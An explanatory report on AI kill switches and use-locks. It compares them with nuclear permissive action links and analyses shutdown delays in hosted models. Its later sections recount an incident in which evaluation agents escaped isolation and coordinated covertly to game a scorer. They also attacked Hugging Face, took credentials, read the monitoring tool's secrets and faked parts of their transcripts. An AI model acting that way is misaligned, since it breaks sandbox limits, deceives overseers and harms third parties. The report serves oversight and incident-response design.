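# Kill switches and use-locks for frontier AI systems, and how to override them in emergencies

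## What kill switches, use-locks and overrides are

A kill switch lets an authorised party quickly stop an AI system or part of its operation. A use-lock keeps a system, or one of its capabilities, unusable until an authorised party opens it. An emergency override is an authorised, exceptional act that opens a use-lock or restores a stopped system because an emergency requires it. Tricking a chatbot into dropping its restrictions is not an override in this sense, because nobody authorised it.

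Kill switches and use-locks come from other fields. Factory machines have stop buttons, and refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these systems as an established form of kill switch. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can pull back an AI model after release, lists similar mechanisms in nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts. Use-locks have a military precedent in permissive action links, the coded locks that keep anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

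On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches for AI (The Indian Express, 2026). About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to build them. Attitudes changed partly because, in July 2026, research models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. The same month, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

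### What there is to stop

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called the model weights. Training sets those numbers and can take months, but the finished file is as easy to copy as any other large file. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. A server loads the weights into its chips and computes a reply to incoming text. Many copies of a popular model run at once, spread over many servers. "Turning the model off" could therefore mean stopping one copy, stopping all of them, or erasing the file.

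Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are offered to the public in hosted form. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests over a network, often through an API (an interface for other programs). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run it. O'Brien and colleagues limited their toolkit to hosted models because they judged the same restrictions largely unenforceable on open-weight ones.

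An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps through tools such as code, accounts and networks. It consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes text to the model, records what has happened and carries out the actions the model selects. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a USA TODAY explainer from September 2026, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the harness to a stage and the model to an actor. The model can be replaced. If OpenAI cuts a harness off, the harness can send its requests to Anthropic, then to a cloud company, then to a Chinese model. Nguyen said a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code that can be anywhere on the internet, and concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong, because a harness can do very little without a model, so an agent could also be stopped if every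 available provider refused its requests. But the providers would all have to coordinate, and their refusal would not stop an agent that runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

### Three things people call a kill switch

"Kill switch" mainly means a way to stop a running system, and that is its meaning in the rest of this report. People also use the term for withdrawing access from users and for halting the development of new models.

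This confusion has practical consequences. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it closed both models to everyone. Alan Rozenshtein called this a kill switch in a Lawfare article that Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises. It also fits the definition in Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, which covers any technical means of preventing access. But the order concerned who could use the models, and a developer can withdraw a model from every customer and still run it internally. In the July incident, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were research models in a test, so cutting off OpenAI's customers would not have stopped them.

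Halting AI development differs even more from shutting down a running model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes capability levels, such as autonomous replication, that would trigger a halt, and limits on the computing power developers may use for training. A government could enforce all of these and leave every released model running. Some of the equipment is the same, though. The paper lists kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between chips among the controls a data centre could use.

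### Where one can intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by intervention level, from hardware up to the software through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the people with technical control over the switch, who need not be the model's developer. Each level allows both surgical and blunt actions. For instance, a network operator can temporarily block a single IP address or break the connections between many addresses.

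Commercial products already offer such a range for agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs. Axios also covers a proposed hardware control called an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and that a chip cannot run at full capacity without.

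| Level | Who controls it | A narrow action | A broad action | Examples drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data-centre operator; the licensing body too, if chips need licences | Disconnect one chip | Withhold licences from a whole class of chips | Feldgoise and colleagues; Axios |
| Data centre | The cloud company or developer that runs the site | Cut power to the cluster that hosts one model | Cut power to the whole site | O'Brien and colleagues; Feldgoise and colleagues |
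| Network | Internet and cloud providers; an organisation's own network staff | Block one IP address | Break connections between many addresses | Feldgoise and colleagues |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Filter out one kind of output | Remove the model from the market | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Account | The provider of the service | Suspend one user | Shut out everyone except pre-approved users | O'Brien and colleagues |
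| Agent tools and credentials | The organisation that deploys the agent, or its software vendor | Halt one session | Halt a whole company account and block its agents' credentials | Axios |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block an address or an account. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for broad action at several levels, whose owners would have to find one another quickly. The campaign group ControlAI complains in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people. Ownership can also be unclear inside a single business. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who gets to press the button when a company buys software with a built-in AI agent, the vendor or the company's head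 of IT.

A system's design can make a level easier to reach. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to separate an agent's execution, supporting infrastructure and inference service from one another where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An operator can then cut the link to the model even if the agent's process will not stop.

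### Actions short of shutdown

Developers of hosted models have options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues catalogued these options in 2023 and called them deployment corrections. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the House bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, complained that the June order left no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

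Throttling slows a system down. A developer can cap the number of prompts per hour, the number of calls a model makes to other software, or the number of users. Such caps can severely limit an agent while barely affecting a person who asks a few questions a day. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit, making it practical to run agents that previously stalled minutes into each hour. Some users then use the agents for political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms.

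Disabling a capability leaves the rest of the model in service. The developer might filter outputs that look like malware or viral genomes, withdraw the ability to browse the web, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes). Suspending accounts instead restricts who can use the model. The developer can put known abusers on a blocklist or, when nobody knows who the abusers are, let only the few users on an allowlist keep access. These exemptions are ordinary permissions that the developer decided on beforehand, not emergency overrides.

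A developer can also return to an earlier version of a system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists this among graduated measures for regulators to consider, along with moving dependent operations onto a backup system. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If the developer cannot tell whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that it withdraw the older versions too.

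The case for these intermediate steps is that a full shutdown disrupts the people who depend on a system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many others had built on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once it was built into many other products. A graduated action is less disruptive, so it is easier to justify early, when evidence is thin. But it is also easier to get around, and it may not be enough against a system that is doing serious damage.

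### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

Kill switches and use-locks differ in how many running copies of a model they stop. A developer can shut down copies on servers it controls, but not copies that someone has downloaded or stolen. Suspending an account blocks one person's access and leaves every copy running. Cutting power to a building stops everything inside, including systems unrelated to the incident.

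A kill switch's speed should be measured from the first sign of trouble to the moment the activity ends, and much of that time may be spent deciding. Axios reports that OpenAI now requires its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Removing the human makes a switch faster but exposes it to false alarms. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching the response to the cause. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, he wants automatic circuit-breakers that trip early and reset quickly, because breaking the connection between the agents ends the trouble. For a system that intentionally works against its operators, he prefers deliberate, authorised escalation, because an adversary adapts to each measure. However, responders may not know in the first minutes which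 kind of incident they face.

A kill switch can be defeated or misused. The owner of a device can tamper with it so that a remote stop command has no effect, and an AI agent might interfere with its own shutdown. An intruder might seize the switch and turn off a service that hospitals or power companies use, a danger The Indian Express raises about back doors in smartphones. Making a switch harder to block also increases the harm it does when someone misuses it.

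Mechanisms also differ in whether their effects can be reversed. Lifting a throttle takes moments, but nobody can restore a model after destroying every copy of its weights. Reversibility here refers to the mechanism's effect, not to what the AI system did before it stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices, so lifting the restrictions before removing the threat would leave everyone exposed to it again.

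### Failing locked and failing open

A designer has to choose what a mechanism does when it breaks or loses contact with its operators. The electric lock on an office door should release in a power cut so that people can escape a fire, but the door of a bank vault should stay locked. Similarly, a boiler's gas valve should spring closed when its power fails, while a valve that supplies cooling water to an overheating machine should spring open. The safe position depends on what the lock or valve controls, so calling a design "fail-safe" does not specify whether it opens or closes.

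A mechanism on an AI system fails locked if its breakdown leaves the system unusable, and fails open if its breakdown leaves the system usable. A kill switch that works by sending a stop command fails open, because if the network is down, the command never arrives and the system keeps running. A designer can make the mechanism fail locked instead by letting the system run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, which is the principle behind the operating licence for chips. An ordinary fault at the office that issues the permissions would then stop the system for every customer.

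### Three hard cases

A use-lock is a restriction that someone is entitled to lift. If a model refuses to write malware only because of its training, the refusal is not a use-lock, since no one has been given the authority to lift it, and anyone who finds the right wording may get past it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training method steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability to produce them. If the developer also checks who is asking and lifts the restriction for verified security researchers, the refusal and the check together form a use-lock.

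An expired subscription locks out one customer while the model keeps running for everyone else, so it is technically a use-lock on an account rather than a kill switch. It is a very weak lock, since almost anyone with a bank card can become an authorised party. It is relevant mainly because a provider that can close an account for non-payment already has much of what it needs to close one for misuse. The provider can also identify paying customers more easily than people who reach the model through another company's app.

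Recalling a model can involve both a kill switch and a use-lock. Suppose a developer stops every copy under a government order and keeps the weights, as the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require. The kill switch has worked because nothing is running, but the developer could start the model again. A use-lock then controls whether that can happen, through the security around the weights file and the rule about who may approve a restart. Keeping the weights lets investigators examine what went wrong and makes a mistaken order reversible, but the weights could also be stolen. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list decommissioning, which can include destroying the data and systems behind a model, as a separate step from taking it off the market.

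## The locks on nuclear weapons

The best-documented use-lock is the permissive action link (PAL), which the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Its engineering is still largely secret, but the US government has declassified many of the orders behind it, and former officers have given conflicting accounts of how nuclear locks worked in practice. The declassified papers also cover the risk that a surprise attack would leave nobody alive to authorise the weapons' use.

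### Always and never

A nuclear weapon is supposed to work whenever the right person orders its use, and never otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* lists accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malicious intent among the things "never" has to rule out. PALs, which Sandia developed, guard against people who try to use a weapon without permission. Other devices keep it from going off in a fire or a plane crash.

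According to War on the Rocks, the political scientist Peter Feaver named the tension between the two demands the "always/never" dilemma. It arises because any condition for using a weapon may go unmet in a war. A code that stops a thief also stops a legitimate commander with a dead radio who can't receive it. Giving the code to more people helps that commander but makes misuse more likely.

The trade-off can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose one officer holds the code, and has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever misusing the code. Now suppose ten such officers hold it, each able to act alone. If survival and misuse are independent from one officer to the next, the chance that at least one survives rises to 99.9 per cent, and the chance that at least one misuses the code rises to about 1 per cent. Requiring two officers to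 act together would reduce the risk of misuse, but at least two would then have to survive.

Some improvements, such as a sturdier radio network, avoid the trade-off because they make an authorised order more likely to arrive without making misuse any easier. But Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, think a network that could withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive and might be impossible to build. They add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than other arms.

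### From a soldier's gun to a coded lock

The Eisenhower administration shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies. Allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs while American soldiers stood guard. In late 1960, a US soldier's gun was almost the only use-lock on the bombs carried by German fighter-bombers in West Germany. Burr (2014) recounts in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* that a senior staff member of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised the soldier to shoot at the bombs if he feared that someone was about to misuse them.

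President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks called permissive action links (PALs), according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for a lock: stopping a single psychotic individual, satisfying the legal and political requirement of US control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces at a time of high tension or in combat, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. He thought each aim was technically harder than the one before. Existing measures went some way towards the first, but he did not think a lock could fully achieve the last until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone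 tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner recommended starting with the equipment available and offered Kennedy five programmes. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for quick take-off. On 6 June, Kennedy accepted the recommendation in National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962). He chose the widest programme, which covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it.

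*The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin 2004) argues that PALs were a response to the danger of physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs for years, points out that Congress distrusted some allies and that the prospect of German nuclear weapons alarmed the Soviet Union. The Pentagon also wanted small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where an invading army might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. PALs made it less dangerous to put them there, so the military benefited from a restriction on itself. Bellovin is right that Kennedy's order did not cover missile crews on American soil, but Wiesner's list included misuse by American forces, so capture was not the only concern.

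The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the programme at the top of the government's priorities. But in 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense discovered that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs.

### What the lock does

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into the weapon. Feaver and Geers describe coded locks as separating possession from usability, so a soldier can guard a bomb, or a thief can steal it, without being able to set it off. This separation only works if the code is kept away from whoever has the weapon. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, from a distant headquarters down to the American custodian beside the weapon. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without the lock, but the lock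 would give much less protection against the custodian.

The earliest PALs were simple locks with short codes. Later models disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, and the owner must then send the weapon back to the factory. Wiesner wanted research on something close to this in 1962. Such a lock does not have to keep an intruder out forever, as long as breaking in leaves the weapon unusable.

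Bellovin distinguishes PALs from use-control systems, which govern the missile or aircraft that carries a weapon. If someone took a warhead off its missile, a use-control system would still stop the missile from launching but would not prevent anyone from using the warhead.

Unlocking a weapon does not authorise anyone to use it. Commanders can release the code to ready a weapon, but the crew must still wait for an authenticated order. War on the Rocks describes the PAL as one of the first barriers to unauthorised use, meant to protect weapons in transit and storage. Once a crew has unlocked its weapons in a crisis, other controls and the crew's own restraint must prevent unauthorised use.

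### When the people with the codes may be dead

The simplest emergency override is to send the code. Wiesner accepted that a weapon would be inoperable if its number never arrived from higher headquarters, but he thought this manageable, since a headquarters that could transmit an order to fire could also transmit the number. The numbers could also be released to custodians in the field beforehand if circumstances demanded it. Relocking a weapon is harder because its custodian now knows the number, so the code has to be changed.

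Both methods work only if headquarters survives long enough to act. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, describes declassified "decapitation" studies that the writer Eric Schlosser obtained (Blair 2014). All of them concluded that a few Soviet nuclear weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. After such an attack, a lock that depended on a code from Washington would have prevented US crews from retaliating.

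Presidents had already prepared for this by delegating authority in advance. On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower authorised instructions under which senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without asking him if there was no time to do so. The conditions included a submarine's missile attack on the United States, a major assault on large US forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on US territory (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor.

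Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself. He said delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In Burr's reading, the text still left room for the US commander in Europe to use nuclear weapons first if Warsaw Pact forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons.

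Feaver and Geers make a fairly good case for delegation. It is legally simple, because the commander carries out an order the president has already given. The president can make that order as narrow as he likes and take back control if communications return. The constitutional line of succession might run through several officials who are dead or unreachable, and few of the others would know how to manage a nuclear war. Delegation also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network built to survive a nuclear war.

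Letting a commander act when cut off from Washington undoes the lock, because the commander must already have everything needed to give a valid order, including any codes. Feaver and Geers add that such a commander would be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. The arrangement then depends on that person's integrity and on a shared understanding of when to act. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The scenarios Burr lists are attacks, not preparations for them.

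If a permissive action link (PAL) fails, the weapon stays locked. But when the authority to use the weapon has been delegated to military commanders, losing contact with Washington can become part of the grounds for using it, so a failure in the command system can permit use instead of preventing it.

Instructions written in advance can also prescribe the wrong response. By 1968, a plan called Project Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in certain circumstances if the president was dead or missing. Feaver and Geers report that Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one of the two countries, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of its delegations in 1976, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some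 elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The current arrangements are not public.

Refusing to delegate launch authority is also dangerous. Blair writes that the Soviet leadership would not hand this authority to subordinates, so it dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. It also adopted launch on warning, a policy of firing before the enemy's missiles land, which risks responding to a false alarm. Arceneaux emphasises the danger of delegating, arguing that passing the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis makes escalation more likely. The two arguments are compatible, because a government that fears decapitation can delegate launch authority, automate retaliation or launch sooner, and each choice weakens the "never" guarantee.

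### The eight zeros

In a 2004 essay, preserved in a copy titled *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), Blair claimed that SAC had defeated a nuclear lock in a much simpler way. Minuteman missiles, which were land-based and controlled by crews in underground launch centres, had an electronic lock that needed an eight-digit code. According to Blair, SAC set the code to 00000000, and crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialled anything else. When Blair told Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, McNamara asked, "Who the hell authorized that?" Blair thought SAC was far less worried about an unauthorised launch than about a safeguard that might delay an authorised one.

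The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether this was true. The military answered that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to a Foreign Policy report quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with documents, including the June 1973 version of a technical manual, which put the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Blair says the 1973 checklist contained no step for dialling a code. The crew member turned a switch, and the panel supplied the code already set on it. Without the checklist, the zeros could be read as a resting position, with crews dialling a real code in wartime. The 1978 manual describes such an arrangement, with a different resting position.

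Blair's best evidence is SAC's history for 1977, which describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them. New panels would work only with a code that arrived in the launch order. So before the change the crews had the code, whatever its digits were. The Air Force's denial addresses only the zeros, not the crews' access to the code. Unless the passages Blair quotes are misleading, he seems to be right that the lock put no technical obstacle in the crews' way. They still had to turn launch keys, and a rule required two qualified people to watch each other.

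SAC fixed the lock because it had decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. It wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant more shifts for each. A sleeping crew member could not watch a colleague, so SAC needed a technical control to make up for the weaker human one. In *The myth of the big red button*, a later account from F.E. Warren Air Force Base, an Air Force officer says that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes needed to enable and launch a Minuteman.

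Bellovin considers it a mistake to tell the episode as a story about PALs, as people often do. The panel controlled the missile, not the warhead, and the zeros are no evidence about the codes on bombs in Europe. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memorandum from August of that year, shows that the department put off a decision on PALs for these missiles until it had a feasibility report.

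### Submarines without locks

Britain and the United States have much the same rule about who can order a nuclear strike. The Republic of Agora (2025) quotes a Pentagon handbook that calls the president "the sole authority" for using US nuclear weapons, and The Japan Times (2025) describes the prime minister as the only person who can order a British strike. But Britain's Trident missile submarines have no coded lock to enforce this rule. A commander with the crew's support could launch without receiving any code, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent*.

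Rear Admiral John Gower, a former submarine commander who later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, attributes the absence of PALs to Britain's policy of "last resort". Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that the country is small enough for one devastating strike to kill the prime minister, any deputies and everyone else who could send an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to every submarine commander, to be opened only after such a strike. According to Forces News, the prime minister is thought to have four options for the letter's instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. If the weapons were locked and the code had to come from London, the commander could not carry out an instruction to retaliate. A code kept in a safe on board would offer little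 protection against a crew that decided to open it.

The letter also delegates authority in advance, but under narrower conditions than Eisenhower's. The commander must first complete a long process to establish that the government has gone. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting (Wikipedia, *Letters of last resort*).

In every other case, Britain relies on procedure. Two authenticated operators handle the prime minister's order at each stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the commander check the message and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic equipment. The missiles have no targets set in peacetime and are normally at several days' notice to fire. These steps make it hard for an outsider to forge an order, but they stop a crew from firing without an order only if enough of its members refuse to take part.

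In 1966 the British government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, told the defence secretary that Britain needed PALs, according to a BBC Newsnight report reproduced in HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders. The Royal Air Force also did without PALs, and until 1998 it had bombs that could be armed with a simple key in a lock like those on bicycles. The lack of PALs is harder to defend for these bombs than for the submarines, because the bombs were kept at airbases, where thieves could reach them more easily and headquarters could contact the guards.

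American missile submarines, like British ones, went without PALs for decades. They relied on procedures that involved most of the crew, and the US Navy was still planning to add coded controls in 1997. A lock that needs a message from home is poorly suited to a submarine at sea because messages are hard to deliver, and it is less necessary there because thieves and foreign soldiers cannot get aboard. Locks made more sense on a runway in West Germany in 1960, where messages were easier to deliver and thieves or foreign soldiers could reach the weapons. No British submarine has launched a missile without authority in more than fifty years of patrols, but this is weak evidence that locks are unnecessary. An event can be dangerously likely and still not happen in fifty years, and American weapons, with and without locks, have never been launched without authority either.

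### What depends on the weapon being an object

A nuclear weapon is a single physical object, so anyone who wants to use it has to get past the lock built into it. Model weights can be copied, and someone who runs a copy elsewhere may be able to run it without the lock. Disabling a weapon after a few wrong codes also works because a thief has no second copy to try, whereas someone attacking a stolen model file can start again with a fresh one.

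Guards make the lock on a nuclear weapon more useful. The owner can count the weapons and notice that one is missing, and a lock that holds for a few hours gives soldiers time to get it back. The lock's usefulness depends just as much on how hard nuclear weapons are to make, because if thieves who couldn't unlock a stolen bomb could easily build another, locking the existing ones would achieve little.

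The Minuteman case doesn't depend on any of this. SAC had physical custody of every missile, and the missiles had locks, but SAC also chose how to set them and might have needed to launch in a hurry. An AI company or government agency that might need a hosted model in a hurry could set its use-lock the same way. An inspector who checked only whether the lock existed wouldn't find out how it was set.

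## Shutting down a model that its developer hosts

A developer that hosts its own model has about as much control over it as anyone can have, because it holds the weights, runs or rents the servers, and can refuse any request. OpenAI had this control in July 2026, when its research agents attacked another company for three days without OpenAI noticing. Most of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agents, while people either had not noticed the problem or had decided it could wait.

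### From alarm to restart

An emergency shutdown starts when a monitor, an employee or an outsider detects a problem. Someone verifies that the problem is real and identifies the system causing it, and someone with authority decides whether to stop that system. If so, operators revoke the agent's credentials and tool access and stop inference. Afterwards they confirm that nothing is still running, preserve the weights and logs, and either restore the service or move its users to a fallback.

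When these steps happen in sequence, their delays add up. Suppose detection takes 15 minutes, verification 30, the decision 20 and the technical work 1. The agent then runs for 66 minutes, and an instant off switch would shorten that by only one minute. An operator can avoid waiting for verification and the decision by pausing the agent first and investigating afterwards, but then every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

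Detecting a problem can take far longer than all the other steps in a shutdown combined. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was looking for figures on public drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity. Until then it could not have shut the agent down in response to the breach, however good its off switch was.

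Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the model running but removes the access those credentials gave the agent. It can also disable programs that the agent has started on other machines and that no longer need the model. But an operator can revoke only the credentials it controls. Similarly, Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can take its own integration offline, but not the model, which belongs to the provider.

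Stopping inference requires the servers to reject new requests and end replies in progress. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI was using to do this for its research models by November 2026. Each training run, test or data-processing job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before it returns a reply. Once someone stops the job, Control Room denies permission, and generation ends within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay occurs because servers keep each permission for a short time instead of requesting a new one for every reply. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

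Stopping the known copies leaves any unlisted ones running, such as an old checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) that one researcher is using. Operators therefore have to search for other running copies and for accounts and programs the agent created. They also have to copy the logs before wiping any machines, which can delay the cleanup.

### The attack on Hugging Face

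The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can develop a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI explained in its technical report that August that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them left messages for one another on a shared service that supplied them with software packages, and some reached the internet.

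Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

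Many agents had tasks with no solution, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not end this attack. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, it disclosed the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributing the attack to an autonomous AI system but saying it could not identify the model.

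The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alarm about agents attacking the company's own infrastructure. Responders traced the attack to files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response to the same attack.

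### Where the time went

The dates in OpenAI's report give these delays:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Security alert about the agents, 27 June | OpenAI takes the shared service offline and revokes the agents' credentials, 5 July | 8 days |
| Agents reach the internet after the evaluations restart, 8 July | Alert about an attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July | 11½ days |
| That alert, 12:03 UTC on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
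| Responders begin stopping the runs, 19 July | Staff report every job on the research model's family shut down, 23 July | 4 days |
| Responders begin stopping the runs, 19 July | Staff find and shut down one more checkpoint, 29 July | 10 days |

In June, the slow step was deciding whether to stop a run. Around 26 May, an internal team had already noticed message-board activity and internet access that was not allowed. On 27 June, the responders correctly linked the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. But the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. This may be partly because hacking is expected in a hacking test, so an alert about one looks less alarming than the same alert about an office computer.

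On 5 July the responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials, and rebuilt it with new restrictions. They had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent had reached an outside website about three hours after the earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began.

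In a letter replying to OpenAI's answers about the incident, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected that the company had let evaluations continue after both alerts (Casar 2026). This is accurate for 27 June but somewhat harsh for 5 July, when OpenAI paused some evaluations. Its mistake in July was to restart them after fixing the faults it had found, without knowing how the agents were cooperating.

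From 8 July, detection was the slow step. OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face through its monitoring while the attack was under way. By the time responders began stopping runs on 19 July, the attack had been over for six days, so a faster off switch would not have helped Hugging Face.

The response on 19 July was also too slow, taking five and a half hours. OpenAI's timeline gives only the start and end of that period, so it is unclear how long verification, decision and technical work each took. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. A shutdown that depends on a monitor is unreliable if agents can disable the monitor, and these agents came fairly close to being able to do so.

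After the runs stopped, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Agents running on a different internal model caused some of the damage on 19 July. They had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the original model would not have removed that material.

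OpenAI preserved the evidence reasonably well, with one large gap. It moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had held administrator access before then, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some had deleted or edited messages, although they thought it unlikely. They also found that agents, as experiments, had faked small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. Logs are safer if a separate system records them continuously in storage the agents cannot write to.

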